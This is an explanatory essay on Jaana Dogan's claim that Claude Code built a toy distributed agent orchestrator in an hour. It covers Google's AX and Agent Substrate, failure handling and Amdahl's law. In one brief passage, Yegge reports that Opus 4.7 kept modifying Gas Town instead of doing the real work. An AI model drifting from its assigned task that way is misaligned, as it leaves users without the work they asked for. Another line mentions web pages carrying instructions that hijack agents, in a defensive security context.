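# Jaana Dogan's report that Claude Code built in an hour what her Google team built in a year

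## What Dogan posted and what she added

On 2 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on the social network X that Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by Google's competitor Anthropic, had generated in one hour what her team had built the year before. This was a distributed agent orchestrator, a system that starts, coordinates and recovers many AI agents running on different machines. Many readers concluded that an hour of AI work now equalled a year of work by a team of skilled engineers, which was not quite what Dogan had said. Over the next day or so she added several details that make that conclusion harder to draw, chiefly that her result was a "toy version", a small working program that shows a design but is not fit for real users.

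### Dogan and the tool

Dogan, who posts as rakyll, gave Claude Code a task very close to her own speciality. She has spent most of her career on software that other programmers build on. In a 2020 podcast interview, Screaming in the Cloud's *Spanning the Globe with Jaana Dogan*, she recalled working on messaging systems in telecoms, then joining Google and happening to sit next to the people who wrote the compiler for Go, Google's programming language. She later joined the Go team, where her work included tools for measuring performance and gRPC, which lets programs on different machines call one another. She then moved to Spanner, Google's globally distributed database. Another podcast episode, O11ycast's *Diminishing Complexity with Jaana Dogan of AWS*, identifies her as a principal engineer at Amazon Web Services, and in June 2024 her profile on the code-hosting site GitHub listed her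 as GitHub staff. She then returned to Google to work on the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to access Google's Gemini models. *Introducing Agent Executor, Google's distributed Agent Runtime* (Dogan and Bao, May 2026) announced an open-source system for running agents that work for hours or days.

Claude Code was ten months old when Dogan compared an hour of its output with something her team had built over a much longer period. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted its release on 24 February 2025 in a weblog post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Anthropic's launch announcement, which had the same title, was mostly about a new language model and offered the tool as a "limited research preview". Programmers could use it from the command line to search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send the finished changes to GitHub. Anthropic reported that in early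 testing the tool had completed in one pass tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

Much changed in those ten months and afterwards. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu of Anthropic recalled watching every small step the first version took. She read each permission request carefully and often refused it, asking whether the tool had checked a particular file. She said the team could hand over more of the routine implementation with each new generation of models.

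Claude Code is a coding agent, meaning a language model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results until a task is done. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines agents more generally, saying that they "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that runs a terminal command. The model itself only produces text. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that when this text contains a request for a tool, the software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next.

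That surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, context and permissions. Strictly speaking, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to Anthropic's glossary for the product. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again to check the fix. The user can interrupt at any point.

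A prompt is the text that goes into the model. Dogan used the word for the description she had typed, but a coding agent's model receives much more than that. The harness puts its own instructions before the user's words, sometimes hundreds of lines, mostly about how to use the tools and how to behave. Every file the model opens and every command it runs adds more text. By the end of the hour, the model may therefore have had more to work from than Dogan's three paragraphs.

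### The posts in order

Dogan opened with "I'm not joking and this isn't funny." She wrote that her team had been "trying to build distributed agent orchestrators at Google since last year", and that there were various options, which not everyone agreed on. In the sentence that spread widely, she said she had given Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour."

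Accounts differ on the date of the post. *The Influentists*, a critical blog essay that embeds it, shows 2 January, while PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, gives 12:57 a.m. on 3 January. Both are right if PPC Land used Central European Time, since it was still the afternoon of 2 January in California.

Dogan soon qualified her claim. In a follow-up that Willison (2026) copied onto his weblog along with the first post, she wrote that the result was "not perfect" and that she was still iterating on it. She advised anyone sceptical of coding agents to try building something complex from scratch with one, in a field they already knew well, so they could judge the output themselves. In a reply that PPC Land dates to 3 January, she said her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained "no real details" because she could not share anything proprietary. To see how good Claude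 Code was, she had made what she called a "toy version", which drew on some existing ideas.

Dogan used the words "toy version" in a public reply on 3 January, a day before the thread in which *The Influentists* (2026) says she added context. The essay treats the episode as a case of hype first and context later. Far fewer people would have seen the reply than the original post, so the essay has a point about what most readers took away, but a weaker one about how candid Dogan was.

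Other replies from the first day concerned the competition. She credited Anthropic with impressive work, said that the industry had never been a zero-sum game, and told someone who asked when Gemini would reach this level that Google was working hard on "the models and the harness". Asked whether Google used Claude Code itself, she answered that the company allowed it only for open-source projects. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team...* (2026) collected these exchanges, together with a short history of AI coding that Dogan had posted:

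- In 2022 the systems could complete individual lines.
- In 2023 they could handle whole sections of code.
- In 2024 they could work across several files and build simple apps.
- In 2025 they could create and restructure entire codebases.

She added that in 2022 she had not believed the 2024 stage could work as a product for developers worldwide, and that in 2023 the level of early 2026 had seemed five years away. This is one engineer's recollection, and her four stages describe the size of the job a tool could take on, not how often it got the job right. Still, she builds developer products, and by her own account her forecasts had been too cautious. That helps explain the tone of her first post, since she was surprised partly by how fast the change had come.

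Dogan gave her fullest statement on 4 January, just under 28 hours after her first post, according to PPC Land's timings. She said she wanted to "cut through the noise". Google had built several versions of the system over the previous year, she explained, but each involved trade-offs and no clear winner had emerged. She wrote that a coding agent prompted "with the best ideas that survived" can produce a decent toy version in an hour or so. She granted that large organisations can suffer from inertia, but said it is also hard to build infrastructure that suits many different uses at a company of Google's size.

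In the rest of the thread, Dogan wrote that it takes years to learn ideas, ground them in products and arrive at patterns that last. Once an engineer has that insight, she said, building is no longer the hard part, and it had become "totally trivial" to use that knowledge to build the thing again. Starting fresh, she added, also leaves behind the baggage of the old code. She had made a similar point about databases in the 2020 interview with Screaming in the Cloud, long before coding agents existed. She said then that Spanner had taken about six years of experiments before its designers figured out the right thing.

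Dogan wrote that her result "isn't production grade and is a toy version, but a useful starting point". Its quality surprised her because Claude Code had given her some good recommendations even though she had not prompted it in depth about design choices. She said she had built it "this weekend". Her first post went up on a Friday afternoon, California time, and she said then that she was still iterating, so the version she assessed on 4 January may well have taken more than the original hour.

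In another reply that day, Dogan wrote that the last 12 months had been "about validating different options for us". She said that by the end she knew the ideal architectural pattern, and that the tool "was able to come up with it without instructions." This seems to conflict with her remark about prompting with the best surviving ideas. The remark may have described how coding agents perform in general, while the reply described her own test. Or her three-paragraph prompt may have contained more of the design than she noticed, which would be easy to miss after a year of thinking about the problem.

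### "Last year" and "a year"

Dogan's first post does not say that her team spent a year building the system, the claim that made the post famous. She wrote "what we built last year", which tells readers when the team built it but not how long they took. Her phrase "since last year", in a post from January 2, could cover anything from a few weeks to twelve months. The Decoder reported in its headline that the team spent a year on the system, and PPC Land wrote that they "spent a full year building" it.

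The reply of 4 January gives the longer reading some support because it mentions 12 months, but the team spent those months validating options. That surely involved writing code, since the team built several versions, but Dogan never said how much of the time went into writing them and how much into comparing or arguing about them. She also didn't give the team's size, so nobody outside Google can work out how much labour the year involved.

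PPC Land also gets the year wrong. It says Google's teams built the versions "throughout 2024", but elsewhere in the same article it spreads the work over 2024 and 2025. Dogan's post is from January 2026, so "last year" means 2025. Her employment history also supports 2025, since she was on GitHub's staff in mid-2024.

The phrase "what we built" is also ambiguous, though less so. Dogan's first post reads as though her team had built one system. Two days later she described several, none of them a clear winner, and did not say which one Claude Code's output resembled, or in what respect. Her later remarks are mostly about architecture (which parts a system has and how they communicate), and having a similar architecture is a much weaker resemblance than doing everything the system does.

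### What Dogan did not publish

Dogan did not release the three-paragraph prompt, the resulting code or a log of the session. A log would ordinarily have existed, because Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic. The log would show how often she stepped in during the hour, what she told the tool, and which of the good recommendations it made without her prompting. It would also show whether anyone tested the program and what the result was.

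Dogan also did not name the model she used, so nobody can repeat her test on equal terms. Claude Code is a harness in which users can switch between several Claude models, and some are better than others at the complex architectural decisions an orchestrator requires. The Decoder reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, was using Opus 4.5 by default at around that time, and Dogan may have used it too.

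*The Influentists* complains that people who post striking results of this kind rarely share their code, data or method. That is true of this case. Dogan had a good reason for keeping Google's own versions private, but it does not obviously apply to the toy, since by her account the prompt contained nothing proprietary. She may have had other reasons, such as an employer's rules on what its engineers publish. Outsiders cannot check her judgement of the result, but it is still useful evidence because few people were better placed to make it.

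The popular inference from all this is that an hour of AI work equalled a year of a team's work. It depends on four premises:

1. **The two systems were equivalent.** Claude Code's program would have to do what Google's did, or come close enough that closing the gap would be quick. Dogan's "toy version" counts directly against this.
2. **The year went into building.** If the team spent much of it choosing between designs, the hour replaced only the part of the year that went into writing code.
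3. **The tool supplied the design.** If Dogan brought the design with her, then the hour depended on the year that came before it, and someone without that year behind them might have got something much worse.
4. **The case shows what such tools do in general.** Dogan reported one task, which she chose and judged herself, in a field she knew very well. The inference needs similar results to turn up for other people and on other kinds of software.

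## What a distributed agent orchestrator must do

The first premise, that the two systems were equivalent, is hard to test while both programs remain private. But in May 2026 Dogan and the engineering director Ethan Bao announced Agent Executor (AX), an open-source system that does the same kind of job. Its documentation describes in some detail what such a system has to do, which gives a rough measure of how much a toy version can leave out.

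Dogan and Bao wrote that AX drew on lessons from "solving these challenges internally". AX shows how Google engineers, including Dogan, approached the same problem a few months later. But neither the announcement nor AX's documentation identifies AX as the system her team built in 2025 or as her weekend prototype, so it can't show what either program contained.

### Why agents need coordinating

A coding agent on a laptop needs no orchestrator because the harness, the conversation and the files are all on one machine, and the user can see a crash and start again. When a company runs thousands of agents for thousands of customers, a machine will eventually restart while an agent is halfway through a six-hour job, or two agents will try to change the same record at once. An agent may also run code it has just written, on a machine that holds someone else's data.

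Agents also spend much of their time waiting for the model to produce text or for a person to approve something. In the abstract for a QCon AI talk due on 16 December, *Session-Tenant Compute & Sandbox Density with AX & Substrate* (2026), Google engineer Shruti Nair says agents are idle for 50 to 95 percent of a session. Their conversations and half-finished files must still be there after the wait, whereas an ordinary web server can discard a request once it has answered it. The simple solution is to keep a container or virtual machine running for every session, but Nair says this wastes computing power, overloads the software that manages the machines, and cuts off live sessions whenever engineers roll out a new version.

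### The parts

Google described how AX's parts fit together in the README (a software project's introductory document) for the first release, Google's *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026). Most orchestrators have some version of the same parts:

- The controller takes the user's request, picks an agent for it and keeps track of what has happened.
- The workers run the agents, each as a separate program and often on different machines.
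- The tools are functions that an agent can call, as in Claude Code.
- The sandboxes are closed environments that limit what an agent, or the code it writes, can reach.
- The shared state is the information that has to outlast any one of these programs, chiefly the conversation and the record of finished work.

One of Google's sample configurations includes a medical research agent that consults the PubMed database. If a user asks about recent trials of a drug, the controller starts the agent, which searches and reads in a loop, much as Claude Code does with files and tests. In the first release, every call to an agent or tool went through the controller, so an operator could see in one place what the agents had done.

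None of this is very hard to write for a handful of agents when nothing fails. Most of the features Google advertises for AX are for handling failures.

### How AX deals with failures

The central mechanism is an event log, a permanent record to which the controller adds numbered entries as a session proceeds. If the controller crashes, its replacement reads the log, finds where the task stopped and continues from there. Engineers call this durable execution. It lets a long task resume after a crash or a planned pause, such as a two-day wait for a manager's approval, without losing or repeating finished steps.

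Agents change files as well as exchanging messages, and Nair says nobody can reconstruct those changes from a conversation log alone. For example, the log may show that an agent installed a piece of software on Monday, but repeating the command on Thursday could install a newer version that behaves differently. AX therefore also uses snapshots, which are copies of an agent's memory and disk at one moment, to return the agent to that point.

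AX also isolates its components from one another. Ordinary containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let hostile code escape the container. Google's systems add a stronger barrier, such as gVisor, which intercepts most of a program's requests to the kernel and handles them itself, or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The barrier matters more for agents than for most software because an agent may run code that no person has read.

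Another problem arises when two components update the same information. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100. Both read the balance as $100 before either spends anything, then each spends $60 and writes back $40. Together they have spent $120, but the recorded balance is $40. AX prevents this by allowing only one writer for a session's state. Both agents would have to send their requests to the controller, which would handle the first, record a balance of $40, and turn down the second. Requests within a session may have to queue, but separate sessions don't have to wait for one another.

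The numbered log also lets a user catch up after their connection drops, since the agent keeps working in the meantime. When the user's program reconnects, it reports the number of the last entry it received, say 12, and the server sends everything from 13 onwards. This resends the missing output without rewinding the agent.

The first release had a separate command, `ax fork`, for trying a different path. It copied the log up to a chosen entry into a new conversation, which could then develop separately from the original. A researcher could use this to see how an agent would have fared with a different instruction at step 12 without rerunning the first 11 steps. For an agent that edits files, the copy also needs a snapshot of the disk, or both branches would start from files that don't match the conversation.

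### What Agent Substrate adds

Google recommends running AX's agents on Agent Substrate, another open-source project that it released in the same week. Agent Substrate runs on Kubernetes, which also began at Google and is widely used to run programs across many machines. Kubernetes places programs in units called pods. It works well for services that run for months, but Royal and Hockin (2026) explained in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that agents generate millions of tool calls that each last less than a second. Starting and stopping a pod for every call would overwhelm Kubernetes.

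Agent Substrate keeps a small number of pods running and moves agents on and off them. When an agent has to wait, the system saves a snapshot of its memory and files to storage and gives the pod to another agent. When a message arrives for the waiting agent, a router finds a free pod, which may be on a different machine, and restores the agent there. Nair says saving an agent takes about 460 milliseconds and restoring one takes under 200.

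In the project's demonstration, about 250 agents share eight pods. That ratio works only if each agent is active about 3 percent of the time, which is less than the most idle sessions in Nair's range. At 95 percent idle, eight pods could serve 160 agents on average, and at 50 percent idle only 16. The demonstration uses a simple counter program, so it shows that the switching works but is weak evidence of how many real agents would fit. If too many agents wake at once, the router can hold their requests until a pod is free.

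The system also keeps passwords and access keys away from the agents. According to Agent Substrate's website, an agent starts with no open network connection and no credentials. When it makes a permitted call to an outside service, a gateway adds the necessary key to the outgoing request. Even if a malicious web page tricked an agent into revealing everything it had access to, the page would not get the key.

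### A payment and a crash

A simple case shows why these mechanisms take so much care to get right. Suppose an agent handles a supplier's bill in five steps:

1. Read the invoice.
2. Check it against the order.
3. Send the payment.
4. Enter the payment in the accounts.
5. Email the supplier a confirmation.

If the controller crashes after step three, a toy version might lose its record of the first three steps because it kept its progress only in memory. Restarting the task would then make the agent begin again with the invoice and pay the supplier twice. If nobody restarts it, the payment is missing from the accounts. The program would still pass a demonstration, because the fault appears only after a crash.

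With durable execution, the controller logs the result of each step as it finishes. The replacement controller reads the results of steps one to three from the log, gives them to the agent and starts at step four. It should not rerun the model on the earlier steps, because a language model can give a different answer the second time. If it chose another order of steps, for instance, the log would no longer match what the agent was doing.

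A crash can still happen after the bank sends the money but before the controller logs it. The log then shows that the payment step began, but not whether the money left. Retrying could mean paying twice, and moving on could mean never paying. A better log would not help, because that information is in the bank's records.

The usual remedy is to give the payment a unique ID, called an idempotency key. The controller writes the ID to the log before it contacts the bank. After a crash, the replacement must resend the same request with the ID from the log, not a new one. If the bank has already made that payment, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The bank's system has to support this.

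The outcome depends on when the crash happens. The comparison below assumes that someone restarts the task and that the controller retries any step with no recorded result.

| Moment of the crash | Progress only in memory | Event log | Event log and payment ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment goes out | Pays once | Pays once | Pays once |
| After the payment, before the log entry | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays once |
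| After the log entry | Pays twice | Pays once | Pays once |

Google lists automatic recovery among AX's features, but the README does not explain what happens when an action on an outside system never returns a result. A company using AX to make payments would probably have to handle that case in its own payment tool.

Dogan didn't say whether her prototype had an event log. It may well have, since the technique is common and a coding agent could write a simple one in minutes. The crash in the middle row could easily go unnoticed in an hour's work, because the program behaves correctly unless the failure falls in a very short interval. To test that case, an engineer has to think of it and then force the crash at the right moment.

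### Gas Town and agent teams

Other programmers were building orchestrators in public around the time of Dogan's post. Steve Yegge, a programmer and long-time blogger, launched Gas Town in January 2026. In the Hacker News thread *Welcome to Gas Town*, the user vessenes described its structure after about 15 hours of use. A "mayor" directs the work, a "deacon" runs operations, a "witness" keeps track of what is true, and many coding agents write the code. A single agent merges all their changes. This last role resembles AX's single writer, since in both systems one component controls the changes that many others request.

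Yegge took a very different approach to failure in Gas Town. Vessenes summed it up as being okay with losing things and rewriting whole subsystems. This is reasonable when agents produce code, which they can write again, but would be reckless if they were sending payments. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a blog essay, notes that people following the field had already seen variations on Gas Town's basic idea "from a dozen directions", including the frameworks LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen.

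Gas Town did not last. In August 2026 Willison quoted Yegge as saying that he had meant it to be reusable but had only used it to build itself. Yegge said it worked well with Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, which kept trying to adjust Gas Town instead of starting on real work. So an orchestrator can have all the right parts and attract a lot of attention without being dependable for others.

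Anthropic added an orchestrator, called agent teams, to Claude Code a month after Dogan's post. It came out in February 2026 alongside Opus 4.6, according to Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026). As Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains, a lead session divides the work into tasks, and the other sessions claim tasks from a shared list and message each other. A task that depends on another stays blocked until the other is complete. The software locks a file while an agent claims a task, so that two agents can't claim the same one.

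The task list and the messages are ordinary files on the user's computer, so agent teams are much simpler than AX, which has to keep its records consistent while machines fail independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, still describes agent teams as experimental and leaves them off by default, and the feature has known problems resuming sessions. Morph notes that teammates running inside the user's main terminal can't resume at all.

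These systems make it easier to believe that Claude Code produced a sensible orchestrator in an hour. Controllers, workers, task lists and message queues were familiar ideas. Nair compares the design of AX and Agent Substrate to Erlang, a language Ericsson engineers developed in the 1980s for telephone systems. It is harder to say whether these public designs explain the choices that impressed Dogan.

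### From a toy version to a production system

Real users depend on a production system, so it has to survive failures, attacks, heavy use and change, and durable execution covers only part of that.

Load is the most obvious difference. A program that coordinates five agents may fail with fifty thousand because, for example, its log can't accept entries fast enough. Royal and Hockin reported that Google's sandbox service for agents could allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster of machines. By October Google had also built a separate system, Agent Compute Engine. Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) wrote in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that Google built it because existing kinds of computing infrastructure could not run hundreds of millions of agents. Engineers have to test for load deliberately. Agent Substrate's code includes a program named glutton that exists only to use up memory,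 disk space and other resources during load tests.

Security takes similar effort. A toy version on its author's computer usually needs no protection from its only user, but a public service has to be protected against hostile users and against web pages and documents containing instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. Agent Substrate's documentation includes a threat model that describes the known risks and which parts of the system trust which others. In AX's first release, the built-in agent needed the user's explicit approval before it ran a shell command. Approval steps like this add work for the orchestrator, which has to pause the agent, wait for an answer and resume it correctly.

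The system also has to suit teams that want different things, which Dogan said in January was hard at a company of Google's size. Her prototype had to satisfy only her, and she knew exactly what she wanted from it. According to AX's announcement, some organisations need to keep everything in their own data centres for legal reasons, while others would rather have Google manage their agents. They may also want to bring their own models, harnesses, tools and security rules.

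An orchestrator also needs tools for the engineers who run it. When one session out of a million gets stuck, an engineer needs to find it, see what the agent was doing and repair it without disturbing the rest. AX's first release had a command that displayed a session's history in a web browser. Agent Substrate has guides to logging, measuring performance and tracing requests between components. None of this makes the agents more capable, and someone building a prototype for a weekend evaluation has little reason to include it.

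Upgrades are particularly awkward for agents that run for days. A session that began on Monday may have to resume on Wednesday, after engineers have upgraded the orchestrator. Either the new version must be able to read the old log and snapshots, or the old version must keep running until its last session ends. A toy orchestrator avoids this problem because its author can delete everything and start again.

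Claude Code could have written many of these missing features quickly too, so their absence after an hour doesn't mean they needed a year. A login system or a tracing tool might take it another afternoon. Testing whether the features hold up is harder to speed up, because it takes realistic load, deliberate crashes and some time in use. Coding agents can help with the testing, but they can't shorten the time needed to see how the system performs with real users.

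### How finished AX was

AX was far from finished when Dogan and Bao announced it as a preview. The README warned that the methods for resuming sessions would go through "major revisions and breaking changes" before a stable release, and Google was not accepting outside contributions because of a major restructuring. AX therefore shows what Google thought an orchestrator needed, but it is weaker evidence of how one works at full scale.

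The warnings were justified, because by 13 August Google had changed the commands, and anyone with scripts for the May version would have had to rewrite them. The August README, Google's *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026), no longer covered branching or the option for replaying missed output. A July version, Google's *Agent Executor (AX)*, had listed branching as a planned feature. The August README still described AX as in early development, with outside contributions paused. It also said that the AX team was working on Google's internal runtime, but that the two projects "operate at different layers today", so AX is not simply a public copy of what Google uses.

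By September Google had changed its approach. InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources AX a Kubernetes Style Orchestrator for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) described a system in which users manage agents much as they manage programs on Kubernetes. According to the project's website, Google's *AX*, a user writes a short file specifying a task, the files and tools it needs, the network addresses it may contact and the model it should use, and AX sets all this up. The website does not mention the event log or the single writer, though Nair's abstract for December still describes single-writer ordering, reconnection and `ax fork`. The file format is still in alpha, which in Kubernetes projects means that the design may change.

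Agent Substrate moved faster. It was released in May with a warning that it was in "VERY early development" and not ready for production use (Agent Substrate, 2026), and its README still listed it as not ready in August. On 5 November Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced version 1.0 and general availability on Google's Kubernetes service. Google had also donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, and the foundation accepted it at its entry level. Two weeks later Baeke (2026), in *Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate*, described running a small Claude-based agent on it, though not in production. He thought it "a bit early" for most of his customers.

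Google had years of related experience, yet it took nearly six months to get one layer from its first public release to version 1.0, and the layer above was still changing. Claude Code is therefore very unlikely to have produced the equivalent of a finished production system in an hour, and Dogan never said it had. It could plausibly have produced a small working program with an architecture like the one her team had arrived at.

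How far Dogan's prototype fell short of her team's versions depends on how finished those versions were, and she did not say whether any of them served real users. If they did, her prototype probably lacked most of the features that made them usable. If they were mostly prototypes too, the gap was smaller than the phrase "toy version" suggests, and the difference between a toy and a production system would explain much less of why the team's work took a year.

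## What the year at Google was spent on

The popular inference also assumes that Dogan's team spent its year building. Besides writing code, a team that develops infrastructure has to find out which of several designs is good and get other teams to agree on one.

These can take very different amounts of time. For example, Google later adopted a rule for AX that only one component may change a session's state. A programmer could write a simple version of this in a few days, and a coding agent in minutes. Finding out whether the rule slows down the agents people use takes longer, because somebody has to run those agents under it for a while. Even if the trial goes well, a team that has built its product around a different arrangement may have good reasons not to switch.

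### What Dogan said about each

By Dogan's account, her team spent the 12 months validating options that all involved trade-offs, and she said little about writing code. In March 2025 she had noticed similar trade-offs in the interfaces through which programs use AI models, complaining that people often got two of the three features she wanted right, but not all three (Dogan, 2025). If those features really do conflict, someone has to decide which one to give up, because writing more code won't resolve the trade-off.

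Dogan wrote in her first post that "not everyone is aligned", and in a statement on 4 January she added that serving many different uses at a large company was difficult.

She also wrote that day that there had been no clear winner among the versions, and that by the end she knew the ideal architectural pattern. These statements are in some tension. Perhaps she had made up her mind and Google had not, in which case the remaining work was mostly reaching agreement. Or the pattern may have been a broad outline that several versions shared, with the trade-offs in the details. In either case, the team seems to have had enough code.

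Exploration is also slow in this field because the models keep changing. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools, 15 of them at big technology companies. Some described systems that got better or worse after a model update, although their team had changed nothing. Workarounds for a weak model could become a hindrance once a stronger one arrived. "Today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern," one said. A design that Dogan's team validated in the spring of 2025 may have needed validating again by the autumn.

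The later history of AX also suggests that writing code was not the main obstacle. Dogan and Bao released AX in May 2026, more than four months after the hour with Claude Code, and wrote that they were developing it in the open to validate the design with real developers. By September, Google had changed the design considerably. AX may not descend from the 2025 system, but the right design for such a system was still an open question even though Dogan could by then build a version in an afternoon.

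### How much time faster building saves

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team considers four designs, one after another. Each takes six weeks to build and six weeks to try out, so the project takes 48 weeks. If a coding agent could build each design in an hour, the trials would still take 24 weeks, and the project would take 24 weeks and four hours.

That makes it about twice as fast. Doing the whole project in an hour would make it nearly 2,000 times as fast, since a working year of 48 weeks at 40 hours each is 1,920 hours.

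The general rule is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI. If *p* is the share of the original time that a tool speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example, *p* is 0.5, and *s* is 240 because six 40-hour weeks shrink to one hour. The formula gives 1.99. A tool that built each design instantly would raise this only to 2, because the maximum for any tool is 1 / (1 − *p*).

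Nobody outside Google knows the value of *p* for Dogan's team. For developers in general, earlier research summarized in the 2019 study *Today Was a Good Day* found that coding took between 9 and 61 percent of their time. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) quote that summary in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) names the study in a blog post. The limits for 9 and 61 percent, and for some higher figures, are as follows.

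| Share of time spent on building | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 9% (lowest study) | 1.1 times |
| 50% (invented example) | 2 times |
| 61% (highest study) | 2.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A team making prototypes probably codes more than most, so its share could be above 61 percent. But even at 99 percent, the other 1 percent of a year's work would still take two or three days. To cut the year to an hour, the team would have to spend almost no time choosing between designs.

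A team could also use the time it saves to try more designs. In the example, 48 weeks would be enough for about eight designs instead of four. That might be more useful than finishing early, especially if none of the first four was clearly the best.

Amdahl's law assumes that everything else takes as long as before, which may be wrong. Faster coding could shorten the trials and the arguments, or it could produce so much code to check that they take longer. The team that makes Claude Code has experienced some of both effects.

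### The Claude Code team's experience

Adam Wolff, an engineer on that team, gave the talk *Engineering at AI Speed* at a software conference in San Francisco about six weeks before Dogan's post. He said that implementation was no longer the bottleneck and that he could prototype almost any change within a day (Wolff, 2025). In his view, engineers used to spend so long on design documents and discussions because building took so much work, and now they could test a design by releasing it. If he is right, some of the time that teams spend on exploration and agreement results from how much work building takes, and the invented example understates the gain.

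Wolff's best example was a failed attempt to move Claude Code's saved conversations from plain text files to SQLite, a widely used database. His first change broke the other developers' setup, and he had to fix it and try again the same day. Within a week, some users couldn't start Claude Code at all because the database component would not install on their machines. Then a colleague working on a feature that involved several processes avoided the database, even though the main reason for using one was to make such work safe, and pointed Wolff to limitations described in SQLite's documentation that he had missed. The team removed SQLite after just over two weeks and went back to text files.

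Wolff was glad he had tried the database, because the experiment went so fast. A committee might have debated the database for more than two weeks and then approved it, since conventional wisdom favored it. But the experiment still took two weeks, because users and colleagues had to run into the problems. It took seven months to find all the ways users' unusual settings could break the shell, the part of Claude Code that runs commands. Wolff's examples support the idea that exploration gets faster when code is quicker to write, but it speeds up far less than writing code does.

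His team also had unusually good conditions for working this way. Its members use their own product all day, colleagues try changes before customers do, and the team can withdraw a bad release quickly. Other teams' products would run on an orchestrator at Google, so withdrawing it after two weeks would disrupt them all. When an audience member asked how the approach would work in finance, with its compliance rules, Wolff said he had not thought about it in depth but would start with internal tools.

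In a later account from the same team, *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026) named verification, code review and security as the bottlenecks that replaced coding. Fung, the team's director of engineering, said the team now plans more with prototypes than with design documents but still wants experts to review security-sensitive code. Wolff and Fung both work for the company that sells Claude Code, so their claims about its speed call for some caution, though they have less reason to exaggerate what still slows them down.

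### Whether a first version settles the matter

Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, replied to Dogan in a post quoted by PPC Land. He wrote that AI "cuts through bureaucracy", and that if indecision paralyses a big organisation, AI doesn't care and "will happily generate a version 1".

This is partly true. Some arguments drag on because there is nothing to test. If two teams disagree about whether a single writer would be too slow, they can now have an agent build one and measure it that afternoon.

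But by Dogan's account, Google had already built several versions and couldn't choose between them. Graham's point applies best to an organisation that can't get started. Claude Code's program may only have given Google one more option.

Fast prototyping could even make choosing harder. Anyone at Spotify with an idea can have a working prototype in an hour or two, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with a Spotify engineering leader. If thousands of employees can do that, somebody has to compare the results. Wolff has seen this problem on a small scale. His team releases features first and edits them later, so some features in Claude Code overlap. When two friends have built similar ones, they have to decide whether to keep one or merge them, which he said takes "a lot of suppression of ego".

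The teams at Google may also have disagreed because they needed different things. A team whose agents each run for a few seconds would care most about cost and speed, while one whose agents run for days would care more about recovery after a crash. Each team can use a prototype to see how well a design meets its own needs, but the teams' needs would still differ.

Large companies often end up with several systems for this reason. In *platform product fit*, lethain writes that teams running shared internal software naturally try to move everyone onto one platform, but product teams start building their own when support for the shared one declines. The author of the software blog Surfing Complexity (2026) attributes such duplication to the extra effort of coordinating across teams rather than within one. His or her favourite example is workflow management systems, which are closely related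 to agent orchestrators, and a reader replied with a public list of them that had reached 364 entries. By that standard, several competing orchestrators inside Google would be normal. The author also argues that meetings and other coordination are real work, even if people often do it badly, which is a less dismissive view of bureaucracy than Graham's.

Work also spends time waiting for approval. apenwarr (2026), the head of the networking company Tailscale, suggests in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* that, as a rule of thumb, each layer of approval makes work take ten times as long.

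- A simple bug fix takes 30 minutes to write.
- With a colleague's review, it takes 5 hours.
- If architects must first approve a design, it takes 50 hours, or about a week.
- If another team has to fit all this into its schedule, it takes 500 hours, or about three months.

If Claude writes the fix in 3 minutes, it saves 27 minutes regardless of how many levels of review follow. That is 90 percent of the total time when there is no review, but less than 1 percent when the whole process takes a week. The factor of ten comes from experience, and apenwarr admits there is no theory behind it, but the conclusion would hold with a much smaller factor.

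Graham might say that companies should drop the reviews. apenwarr agrees that they need fewer, but warns against removing them without another way to ensure quality, since mistakes do more damage as a company grows. He suggests, among other things, having several small teams compete to build the same component and keeping the best result. Google had already built several versions in 2025, though Dogan did not say whether separate teams made them. Coding agents would make such a contest much cheaper, but the company would still have to choose which version to keep.

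### Whether describing the problem is now the hard part

Another commenter, Thomas Power, wrote that a clear problem description "now compresses a year of committee debate" and other overhead into an hour. He concluded that the bottleneck had moved from implementing a solution to describing the problem.

Claude Code probably didn't shorten the debate at Google, since most of it had already taken place, and Dogan didn't report that her prototype changed anyone's mind there. Writing the description can't have been much of an obstacle either, since it was three paragraphs long and, she said, not very detailed. Working out what to write may have taken far longer, but that counts as exploration rather than articulation.

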